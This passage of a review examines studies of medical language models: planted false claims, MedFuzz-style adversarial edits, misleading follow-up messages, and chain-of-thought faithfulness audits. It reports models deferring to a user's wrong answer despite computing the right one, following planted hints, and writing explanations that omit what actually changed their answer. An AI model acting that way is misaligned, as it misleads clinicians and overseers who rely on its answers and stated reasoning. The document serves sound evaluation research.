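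Members of the same group later repeated the test on GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o. Their preprint, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67% (23 out of 300). If the other two figures also come from 300 runs each, chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between the models. However, "adopted or elaborated" may be a broader criterion than the first study's "elaborated", in which case GPT-5 might not be worse than GPT-4o.

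The effect of the warning prompt on GPT-5 is more informative than the comparison between models. When warned, GPT-5 avoided building on nearly all the fabrications, so its failures without a warning can't have come mainly from an inability to recognise fabrications. It may have treated the case description as reliable unless told otherwise, which would usually be sensible because a clinician who mentions a test result normally has one. The warning may also have made GPT-5 treat every detail as doubtful, and only tests on cases without a fabrication could rule that out.

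### False claims about real medicine

A larger study from Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used false claims in three kinds of text: real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. The researchers presented each item in several versions, ranging from neutral to emotional or leading. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

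Several models accepted the advice about cold milk as ordinary guidance. Mistakes in discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct.

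The discharge notes and Reddit posts contained different false claims, so comparing them doesn't establish that writing style affected how well the models did. Many people have probably refuted the common myths from Reddit in text that the models trained on, whereas the recommendations that researchers made up for the discharge notes had no published refutations. The models might therefore have done better on the Reddit claims even if both sets had been written in the same style. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the same false claim into a discharge note and a Reddit post.

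The different versions of each item are better evidence of the effect of wording, since they change the wording but keep the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the versions that used a logical fallacy to support the claim made the models less likely to accept it. In the pooled results, appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

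Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, compared adding false claims with rewording. They took 100 items each from PubMedQA, MedQA and a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which the models had to classify by the writer's attitude to the vaccine. In one condition, they put a false health claim before the item, with a disclaimer that evidence did not support it. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday ones. They tested four small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano.

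Average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points after the false claims and by 1.4 points after the rewording. Over 1,200 answers, these are net losses of 86 and 17 correct answers. Averaging the four models' accuracies for each task shows that the changes differed between tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy on original items | Change after a false claim (points) | Change after rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
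| PubMedQA | 56.5% | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| MedQA | 61.3% | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Attitudes in vaccine tweets | 72.3% | −12.3 | −0.5 |

More than half of the drop in correct answers after false claims were added came from the tweets, which don't ask a medical question. On MedQA, the four models together gave 14 fewer correct answers out of 400 after false claims were added and 9 fewer after rewording. The difference between the two is too small to support a general conclusion. Mistral-7B accounted for 11 of the 14, while Qwen2.5-7B answered two more questions correctly with the false claims than without them.

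Zhao and Yang describe the confidence intervals before and after the false claims as non-overlapping, but they overlap for three of the four models. Their count of changed answers is more useful. After a false claim, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed 58 or 59 of 300 answers (about 19.5%), but the net loss of correct answers was only 18 for Qwen and 24 for GPT-4.1 nano.

It's also unclear whether the content of the false claims caused the models to change their answers. An automatic search matched claims to questions by shared words, and some claims had little to do with the question they were added to. One claim about admission to intensive care preceded a question about sex differences in survival after lung cancer surgery. The correct answer was "yes", but three of the models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". A claim about intensive care gives no reason for that change.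 The extra sentence may have distracted the models, or the disclaimer about missing evidence may have made their answers more cautious in general. Adding a true sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the claim being false.

### Traps in conversations and case reports

Lu and colleagues' benchmark, MHB, contains falsehoods planted in longer material. Its 4,695 items use 14 types of trap, including invented drugs and tests, non-existent guidelines, wrong facts about real treatments and outdated recommendations. Some items are conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to include a trap. The others combine an unaltered published case report with a question that the report can't answer.

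In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. The assistant originally recommended calling the emergency services. In the altered version, it suggests stress or fatigue as the cause and advises resting at home, and the user then asks how best to rest. The model under test has to write the next reply, so it has to contradict advice that appears to be its own. Another example, based on a case report, asks for the "CRHI" of a tumour, an index that does not exist, and how it should guide treatment.

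DeepSeek-R1 graded the replies against 20,288 short criteria. Sixty physicians checked that the criteria matched the traps. The table shows the share of criteria that each model failed, which Lu and colleagues call the hallucination rate. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Conversations | Case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
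| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% |

The last figure is an estimate based on Llama's combined rate of 57.5% and a weight for case reports inferred from the other models' results. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest combined rate, 29.1%.

These rates are the share of criteria failed, not the share of replies that contain a hallucination. A model could make one false statement in every reply, fail one of three criteria each time, and have a rate of 33%. A model can also fail some criteria by leaving something out. One criterion for the CRHI question requires the reply to discuss kidney function, so a model that correctly said the index does not exist but didn't mention the kidneys would fail it without having stated anything false.

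Two of the tested models could have had an advantage, because Gemini wrote the traps and DeepSeek judged the replies. Gemini had the lowest rate on case reports, although Claude, which had no other role, was close behind. The judge could also mark the same reply differently on a second attempt, because its temperature of 0.5 leaves some randomness, although Lu and colleagues describe that setting as deterministic.

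Models often failed when the conversations contained invented entities or sources, and when the case reports contained wrong claims about established facts. Outdated recommendations also caused problems, particularly for GPT-4.1 and Llama, but only 96 of the 4,695 items included them.

### Misleading patient characteristics

Earlier work had shown that a model can answer incorrectly even when the question contains no false medical claim. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to add patient details to MedQA questions to steer another model towards a wrong option. GPT-4 was allowed to appeal only to stereotypes or misconceptions, and the correct answer had to remain obvious to a knowledgeable clinician. After each attempt, GPT-4 could read the other model's reasoning and confidence and try again, up to five times.

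In the published example, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The correct diagnosis is sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added to the question that the family was poor, that the parents relied on herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. The model under attack then changed its diagnosis to haemoglobin C.

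Some of these details are clinically relevant, not just stereotypes. Ancestry and family history affect the probability of an inherited disease, as Ness and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't outweigh the blood smear. A clinician would have good reason to include such details, which makes the example more realistic. Medical exams restrict them to avoid rewarding stereotypes, so a high exam score is weak evidence of how a model will handle them.

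Ness and colleagues also tested whether the content of the additions mattered or any extra text would have had the same effect. They wrote 30 harmless versions of each addition with the same sentence structure. In one, the boy's parents were researchers from a region where malaria was more common. For the sickle cell question, none of the 30 moved the model's answer as far as the misleading version did. The other striking cases physicians had picked out were less convincing, with *p*-values from 0.1 to 0.63. In the weakest of them, the harmless versions usually had at least as large an effect as the misleading one.

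The procedure also exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy. GPT-4 attacked only questions that the tested model had answered correctly, so accuracy could fall but not rise. The models also chose their words partly at random, so a correct answer could change by chance on any of up to five attempts. Even so, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained close to the human average of 76.6% after five attempts.

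In 10–20% of successful attacks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the written explanation mentioned none of the added details. Earlier studies also found that models' explanations can omit what influenced the answer.

### Misleading context after the first answer

A clinician who doubts a model's answer may look something up and ask the model to reconsider. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested this on all 1,273 questions in a version of MedQA. After the model answered the unmodified question, the researchers sent a follow-up message and recorded its second answer.

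Some follow-ups only asked the model to check its reasoning. Others suggested a wrong option, for example by mentioning that a senior clinician favoured it. The rest added four to ten sentences of context written by GPT-4.1. Two of the four types of context had to support the most plausible wrong option while being medically accurate and not contradicting the correct answer. The third type supported a diagnosis that was not among the options, and the fourth described atypical cases or limitations of the correct answer.

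For comparison, the researchers also added hints towards a wrong option to the original question, using prompts from an earlier study. The table gives the accuracy in each condition, averaged over the messages.

| Model | Original question | Hint in the question | Neutral request to check | Wrong option suggested afterwards | Context added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
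| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 78.8% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% |

Added context reduced every model's accuracy by about a third to a half of its original value. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, falling to 13.5% when the message presented the context as information the user had found. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the context must have been steering the model towards particular wrong options.

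Manczak and colleagues conclude that models withstand misleading material in the first message but not in later ones. Their results don't separate the effect of the later message from the effect of its content, because they never put the misleading context from later messages into the original question. They did test wrong suggestions in both places, though in different words. When the suggestion came in a later message, Claude did much worse and MedGemma 27B moderately worse, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini lost fewer than three points and MedGemma 4B did slightly better. The two GPT models may therefore have failed because a detailed argument for a wrong option is persuasive wherever it appears.

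Some of Claude's losses in the other conditions may come from a tendency to change its answer whenever someone asks for a review. A message asking it to identify and remove any assumptions that went beyond the question reduced its accuracy from 91.2% to 69.6%. A request to re-read the question and verify its reasoning reduced it to 81.5%. Neither message contained misleading information. The same requests had little effect on the other four models.

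The wording used to introduce the context also affected some models' scores. Two conditions added the same kind of text, one after "Here's some additional context to consider" and the other after "I found this relevant information". Claude scored 29.9% with the first introduction and 13.5% with the second, while GPT-4.1 scored 49.0% and 47.8%. The researchers chose the second to imitate systems that search for documents and give them to the model. Such systems are meant to reduce hallucination, but a passage that is accurate but only partly relevant could increase it.

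General instructions told Claude and the GPT models to put truth first and to avoid sharing the blind spots of the doctors they were helping, but removing these instructions made little difference to the results. The cautionary prompt worked much better for GPT-5 in the test of invented details. This may be because a warning helps a model reject a false statement, whereas accurate context contains nothing false to reject.

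In 85% of combinations, several misleading messages together reduced accuracy less than their separate effects would predict. Some models recovered part of their lost accuracy after a further message.

### Accepting a premise, deferring to a user and inventing a fact

A model accepts a false premise when it answers a question without challenging something untrue that the question assumes. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tests models on cancer questions that contain such premises. A model asked how the CRHI should guide treatment might reply, "Use it alongside the tumour's stage." This reply treats the index as real but adds no details about it.

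If the model goes on to say that a CRHI above 40 calls for chemotherapy, it has invented the threshold, even though the user supplied the name of the index. This is usually more dangerous, since the user now has a specific false number to act on. Omar and colleagues' first study counted elaborations on a fabricated detail. Their second counted adopting the detail and elaborating on it as one category, so the 65% for GPT-5 doesn't show how often the model added a falsehood of its own.

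Deferring to a user is different because the model may have the correct answer and give it up. In one of Manczak and colleagues' examples, MedGemma 27B correctly calculated that 4% of people with hepatitis A died. After the user mentioned that an answer checker expected 25%, the model calculated 4% again but chose 25%. The question itself contained no false premise. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes another form of this problem, in which models complied with illogical medical requests although they had the information to challenge them.

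Two of the tests included the same models, and their results suggest that a model can have one of these weaknesses without the other. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest failure rate in MHB's conversations, but it lost almost half of its correct answers when a user suggested a wrong option. Those suggestions barely affected GPT-4.1, but it failed more than half of the criteria on MHB's case reports. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a precise comparison, but someone who chose a model using only one of the tests could easily pick one that does badly on the other.

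The failures probably need different remedies. A lookup in a drug database could catch Neurostatin, but it wouldn't have helped MedGemma 27B, which already had the right number. For models that comply with illogical requests, Mass General Brigham reports that targeted training improved the responses. To find out which problem a model has, researchers can ask it about the added detail separately. If it describes the CRHI as a standard index, it lacks the knowledge. If it correctly answers that no such index exists but uses the index when a question mentions it, the problem lies in how it handles the question.

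Repeating a user's falsehood is sometimes partly correct. If a doctor asks for a summary of the discharge note that contains the advice about cold milk, leaving the advice out without saying so would make the summary unfaithful to the note. The safest response is to report the advice and warn that it is wrong. A test that only checks whether the false claim appears in the reply would mark this response as a failure.

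Misleading context can also produce a wrong answer without any hallucination. A model that overestimates the importance of a family history may describe every fact in the case correctly and still choose the wrong disease, which is an error of judgement. Manczak and colleagues, like Bedi and colleagues, scored only the final answer letter, so their figures don't separate such errors from hallucinations.

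### Why test rates are not rates in ordinary use

GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of cases where there was one. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often users' questions contain such details. If one question in 50 did, and GPT-5 reacted as it did in the test, fabrications of this kind would affect 1.3% of its answers. If one in 1,000 did, they would affect 0.065%. The experiments can't show how common such questions are, because the researchers supplied all the falsehoods.

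Users' real mistakes also differ from planted ones. Physicians wrote or checked many of the planted falsehoods to make sure they were plausible, whereas users misspell drug names, confuse two tests or remember half of what a doctor told them. A model may catch some of these mistakes more easily than a carefully invented syndrome. Others may be harder to handle, because the user believes them and will repeat them when the model corrects them.

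The experiment by Manczak and colleagues sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often models go wrong in practice, though they describe their results as lower bounds on vulnerability because real medical conversations involve further difficulties. GPT-4.1 had the correct answer to each question and wrote a passage to support a particular wrong answer. A user who looks something up will sometimes find a misleading passage, but will often find one that supports the correct answer. Real conversations may be harder than the experiment in other ways.

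The rates are more useful for comparing models or prompts under the same conditions, as long as the comparison accounts for how serious the falsehoods are. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of them about things that don't exist, and sorted the unsupported content in the replies by its possible consequences. An ordinary hallucination rate counts a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol equally, even though a clinician who looks up the citation will simply find nothing, while one who follows the protocol may harm the patient.

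## Editing the written reasoning, and whether the answer depends on it

In some of the attacks by Ness and colleagues, models changed their diagnoses because of added patient details that their explanations never mentioned. Such an explanation misleads anyone who reads it to learn why the model chose its answer. Researchers study this problem by editing the chain of thought, or the question behind it, and checking whether the chain and the answer change.

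### Faithful, unfaithful and non-causal reasoning

A chain of reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If a model rejects a drug because the patient is pregnant, a chain that gives the patient's kidney function as the reason is unfaithful, even if everything in it about the kidneys is true.

A chain is causal if the answer depends on it, which is separate from whether the chain is faithful. A model may settle on an answer before it writes anything and then describe its reason accurately, so the chain is faithful but has no effect on the answer. A chain can also be causal and unfaithful. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), researchers added a cue pointing to one option and tracked the model's confidence as the chain progressed. In small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, chains that never mentioned the cue often still led the model towards the cued option.

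Some definitions don't make this distinction clearly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a chain as unfaithful if the model constructed it afterwards to justify a predetermined answer, or if its steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. By that standard, a chain with no effect on the answer is unfaithful even if it describes the model's reasons correctly. Xu and colleagues instead call a chain "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did. They claim to have shown that medical chains are decorative, but this doesn't establish whether the chains mislead anyone, and a decorative chain could still help a reader who checks its claims.

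### The audit of 14 models

Xu and colleagues published their audit in August 2026. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Nine of the models are small and open, and four of those are specialised in medicine. Two more, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, were trained in extended reasoning. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the companies' servers. The models produced about 364,000 responses, about 54,000 of them to non-medical questions included for comparison.

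Seventeen of the 30 edits alter the chain. They cut it short, delete a step, change a number, insert an irrelevant sentence, swap neighbouring steps, replace words with synonyms or reverse a phrase joined by "and". The model then continues from the edited chain, with the original question still in its context. The other 13 alter the question. They remove a sentence, change the patient's age or sex, add an irrelevant sentence, negate a finding, reverse a severity word or change a time phrase. The model then solves the edited question from the beginning.

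The mountain sickness question shows how the researchers score a question edit. After they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute condition and chose acetazolamide, so the chain didn't reflect the edit and the answer didn't change. Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who live at high altitude produce too many red blood cells. Acetazolamide may be right, since doctors have used it for the chronic disease too, but the chain contains no valid reason for choosing it.

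For each of the 11 models whose reasoning chains they could read, Xu and colleagues recorded both observations for 965 edits to age, sex, negation and severity. They counted a chain as registering an edit if it contained the new word or, for edits that negated a finding, any of several negative expressions.

The Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR) is the share of edits after which the chain doesn't register the change and the answer stays the same. Across the 11 models it was 72.9%. The chain registered the edit in 10.5% of cases, made up of 2.9% in which the answer also changed and 7.6% in which it stayed the same. In the remaining 16.6%, the answer changed but the chain didn't register the edit. The 7.6% and 16.6% figures were calculated by subtraction and match the paper's appendix.

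| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Chain doesn't register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% | 89.5% |
| Total | 80.5% | 19.5% | 100% |

Nine of the 11 models had a CDR between 68.1% and 95.9%. The model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a CDR of 50.9% and Meditron-7B had 25.6%, mainly because their answers often changed without any mention of the edit. Meditron-7B was unstable in general, changing 40% of its answers when the researchers inserted only an irrelevant sentence into its chain. At the other extreme, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B wrote chains of about 21 words, which left little room to mention the edit. Without those two, the overall CDR is 68.5%.

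### What the four cells reveal

Despite its name, the Chain-Decoupling Rate of 72.9% doesn't show that the answers were disconnected from the chains. If an answer depended entirely on the chain, it would also stay the same when the chain did. In the mountain sickness example, Llama may have misread the question, reasoned about the acute disease and followed that reasoning to acetazolamide. In that case, the chain didn't match the question, but the answer still followed from the chain.

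The 16.6% of cases where the edit changed the answer without any sign of this in the chain are better evidence that chains are a poor guide to answers. They make up 85% of the changed answers (16.6 out of 19.5). Random word choice can't explain the changes, because the models always output the most probable next word fragment.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of the same problem from a single MedQA question. They estimated how much each part of the case affected a Claude model's answer and compared this with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. The patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects, at least 0.38 on the researchers' scale, but the explanations frequently omitted both and always mentioned the physical examination, which had an effect of 0.05.

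The table also gives weak evidence that the chain has some influence on the answer. Answers changed in 28% of the cases where the chain reflected the edit (2.9 out of 10.5) and in 19% of the cases where it didn't (16.6 out of 89.5). Without Meditron-7B and the DeepSeek model, the figures are 20% and 11%. This correlation doesn't establish that the chain affects the answer, because a more medically important edit is more likely to change both.

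### The clinicians' review

An unchanged answer is often the right response to these edits. The clinicians found that the original answer stayed defensible in 98.5% of questions, though this includes some that one or both considered ambiguous. They agreed that the correct answer clearly hadn't changed in 60.4%, and they never agreed that a different answer had become correct. Since the unchanged answer was usually acceptable, the fault that the CDR detects must lie mostly in what the chain leaves out.

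Some of the edited questions made little sense. The stricter clinician judged 26.9% of them invalid, and the more lenient one 5.6%. The edits follow fixed rules, and the age rule changes any age between 18 and 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85. For example, MedQA includes a 55-year-old postman with leg pain, and the rule could change his age to 5. A model that ignored the changed age might be treating it as a misprint.

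The clinicians also reviewed 75 answers that had changed. One judged 17.3% of the changes harmful and the other 33.3%, and they agreed on ten of the harmful changes (13.3% of the 75). Nearly half of the 75 came from the two models trained in extended reasoning, so the sample doesn't represent all the models evenly. Because the 13.3% counts only changed answers, the share of all edits that led to harm would be much smaller. The 13.3% figure measures the danger of unstable answers, and that danger would be the same if the models had written no chains of thought.

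### Does the answer depend on the chain?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the chain doesn't drive the answer. Their argument has four premises:

- A chain that drove the answer would register clinically meaningful edits to the question, and most chains don't.
- Damaging such a chain would lower accuracy, and it doesn't.
- A model that relied on its chain would do worse without one, and most models don't.
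- The closed models behave in the same way as the open ones.

The premise about registering edits assumes that a chain states explicitly whatever it uses, but a chain could paraphrase an edit from "acute" to "chronic" as "a longer disease course". Xu and colleagues tested for this by having Qwen2.5-14B, one of the audited models, judge whether each chain used the edit in any wording. The CDR was 74.3%, so paraphrases don't explain the result. Word matching had in fact counted too many chains as registering an edit. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that about half of the chains counted this way hadn't registered the edit. They had often been counted because they contained an unrelated negation.

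Irrelevant details are a bigger difficulty. Judging by how often each type of edit found something to change, roughly three in five of these edits altered only the patient's age or sex. Reasoning about how a drug acts need not mention that the patient is now 75. There is also no baseline for how often the original chains mentioned the original details. The 10.5% rate after the edits would be unremarkable if the original rate was 12%, but alarming if it was 80%.

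Averaged over five kinds of edit to the reasoning chain, accuracy moved by no more than 1.7 percentage points in 12 of the 14 models, and fell by 3.2 points in Meditron-7B and 4.1 points in OpenBioLLM-8B. But the edits did little damage to the chain, so these figures do not settle whether the answer depends on it. The main text says one edit replaces a decisive word, but the appendix shows that it changes a random number, which might be the 2 in "Step 2". One of the inserted sentences is a reminder about the order of operations, and the synonym edits replace words such as "compute" and "multiply". These edits seem better suited to arithmetic than to medicine, and none deliberately introduces a false medical claim.

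Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a harsher edit, replacing one step with a mistaken version and having the model continue from there. If the final answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring its written reasoning. In the mountain sickness example, the mistaken step could recommend digoxin, one of the wrong options. A model that then chose digoxin would clearly depend on what it had written.

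Accuracy can also stay stable while many answers change. Cutting the chain short changed between 11% and 53% of answers in the seven open models with a published rate. In each of these models, inserting an irrelevant sentence changed fewer answers, by 8 to 18 percentage points. So the missing steps probably affected some answers, and the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out. Xu and colleagues also report that most models committed to their answers early, but they counted a model as committing early if any one of three shortened chains led to the original answer.

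Even if a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is heavily damaged, the intact reasoning may have mattered, because the model can still see the question and solve it again. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that tests that insert mistakes count a model's reasoning as unfaithful when the model overrides the mistakes and answers correctly, which is perhaps what its users would want.

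*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that such tests can confuse: whether a model needs its reasoning chain, and whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. Its central claim is that the chain's causal role depends on task difficulty. Many medical exam questions, including the one about mountain sickness, require little more than recalling a fact. A chain may matter more in a dose calculation, where each step uses the result of the one before.

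The test without chains gives the clearest evidence against calling the chains "decorative". Across the nine open models, the median change from writing a chain was a 0.4-point drop in accuracy, but the drop was 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 12.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.4 for Meditron-7B. Drops this large show that the chains affect these models' answers, though part of the loss could come from the different instructions or from badly formatted replies. Xu and colleagues attribute Meditron-7B's loss to derailed chains, which would be one way for a chain to influence the answer.

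Xu and colleagues stored only the closed models' answer letters, so they couldn't calculate a CDR for them. They report that 5–10% of these models' answers changed after destructive edits and that accuracy barely changed after damage to the chain. Both results would also fit a competent model that noticed each edit, recognised that it didn't matter and said so in its chain. The CDR results therefore cover only 11 small models, which answered 24–68% of the original questions correctly, and may not apply to stronger ones.

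This evidence suggests that a reader can't tell from these models' chains whether a particular detail of the case affected the answer, though it doesn't rule out that the chains influence answers. Better instructions may not help much. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B to choose only an answer that followed from their written steps, and this hardly changed how edits affected their answers.

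### Removing the evidence that a step cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested stronger closed models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 MedQA questions. Their first experiment edits the question, although they describe it as removing reasoning steps. The model writes up to five steps and supports each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then replace one of the quoted passages in the question with "REDACTED", ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

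Redacting the evidence that a step cites tests whether the answer depends on it, but many exam cases contain more evidence than the diagnosis requires. In the published example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes, which together indicate Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the hair and the blood cells, and the next sentence mentions the infections again, so a sound diagnosis should stay the same.

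Between 10% and 12% of redactions changed the answer, depending on the model. The researchers never removed a step from a chain, so the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) overstates the result when it says that only about 10% of reasoning steps are individually causal. The models also ran at their default settings, which normally allow some randomness, so a few answers might have changed without any redaction.

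Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which is true of the rates but not of the number of answers. For GPT-5, redaction made 5% of the correct answers wrong and 31% of the wrong answers right. GPT-5 had started with 92 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so on average it lost about 4.6 correct answers per redaction and gained 2.5. All three models became less accurate overall. The paper's text gives Claude's loss as one percentage point, while its table shows a fall from 86% to 78%.

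### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

In another experiment on the same questions, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. They then checked whether the model's short explanation mentioned the hint.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
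| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These losses are far larger than those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lost at most two points when Manczak and colleagues put hints in the original question. The wording of the hints probably accounts for much of the difference. Afolabi and colleagues' hint presents the answer as a fact, apparently on the authority of whoever set the question, and a student who trusted the examiner might also choose B. Following the hint is clearer evidence of poor judgement about a medical case than of poor reasoning about the prompt.

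GPT-5 and Gemini followed the hint in most cases and never acknowledged it, which is harder to excuse. Claude sometimes mentioned the hint but was no more resistant to it, choosing the hinted option in about 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned the hint. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, found something similar in models that answer questions about chest X-rays, where acknowledging an inserted cue didn't ensure a well-grounded explanation.

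The models may have left out the hint partly because Afolabi and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests of this kind count an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. In their experiments on general questions that need several steps, giving models more room to reason greatly increased how often they mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

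*MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, tested a wider range of hints on 1,804 medical questions. The seven types of hint include a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, a supposed clinical guideline and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each type had two versions favouring different options. A prompt without a hint brought the total to 15 prompts per question, and seven models from 2024 and 2025 produced about 189,000 responses.

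Their formula for faithfulness gives the share of all hinted runs in which the model switched to the hinted option and its chain mentioned the hint, but the published scores seem to be shares of the switches alone. If a model switched in 20 runs out of 100 and mentioned the hint in 15 of those, it would score 15% under the formula and 75% as a share of switches. The formula would also give zero to a model that never followed a hint, however faithful its chains were. One caption describes the published scores as conditional probabilities, and the open model QwQ-32B scored up to 84% while resisting hints better than average, which would be impossible under the formula.

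On that reading, GPT-4o mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of the cases where it switched its answer, although it and OpenAI's o4-mini-high were about ten percentage points better than the open models at resisting hints. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of the faithfulness scores because it often gave no explicit chain of reasoning. Faithfulness scores were lowest, averaging below 10%, for hints embedded in structured content and hints that referred to the model's own earlier answers.

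Resisting hints and admitting to them are therefore different abilities, as Claude's results also suggest. Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and a safety score that combines the two abilities. The correlation is −0.53 across seven models, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

### Ignoring damage but following a hint

Models keep their answers when researchers damage the chain but abandon them because of a one-line hint. These can both happen because the final answer depends on the question, the options, any hint and the chain together. Suppose, for illustration, that the facts of the case favour A over B by three points and the chain adds one more point to A's lead. Deleting the chain leaves A three points ahead, so the answer stays the same even though the chain had some influence. A hint worth five points to B changes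 the answer with or without the chain.

A model can often recover the information in a deleted step from the question, whereas a wrong hint adds information that conflicts with the question, and a model trained to follow instructions may give that hint weight. The size of the change also matters. Xu and colleagues deleted or rearranged steps, while Afolabi and colleagues named a specific wrong answer. Neither group applied both kinds of change to the same models, so the difference in results may also reflect differences between small open models and large closed ones.

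A hint toward answer B can affect the model's answer in two ways. The model may choose B because of the hint and then write a justification that has no effect on the choice. Or the hint may cause the model to write an argument for B, which then causes it to choose B. In the second case, the written reasoning affects the answer even though it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can work this way.

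A simple experiment could help to show whether a hint in a medical question affects the answer through the written reasoning or directly. Researchers would keep the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present, delete the hint from the question and ask for a final answer. If the model still chose the hinted answer, B, the reasoning would be carrying the hint's influence. If it returned to A, the hint had probably been acting directly. Tracing the effect inside the model would be more informative, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that had done so.

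### Hallucination, or only poor evidence

Llama's chain about mountain sickness contains a hallucination, but most of the cases behind the 72.9% could be free of false statements. A chain that leaves out the patient's new age may be accurate in every sentence, so the CDR is not a hallucination rate. To count hallucinations, someone would have to read the chains and separate those that contradict the edited question from those that only omit the edit.

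The changed answers are also ambiguous, because the reasoning behind them may contain an invented fact or give too little weight to a true one. A switch from an urgent diagnosis to a harmless one can endanger a patient, but Xu and colleagues asked their clinicians to judge only the new answer.

Wrong hints are more likely to produce hallucinations, because the model has to justify a false answer. If a hint pointed to leukocyte adhesion deficiency for the baby with silver hair, a model might falsely claim that silver hair is typical of that disease. Or it might write only that recurrent infections suggest an immune disorder, which is true but doesn't justify the choice. Afolabi and colleagues counted the wrong choices and the missing acknowledgements, but didn't check the medical claims in the models' explanations.

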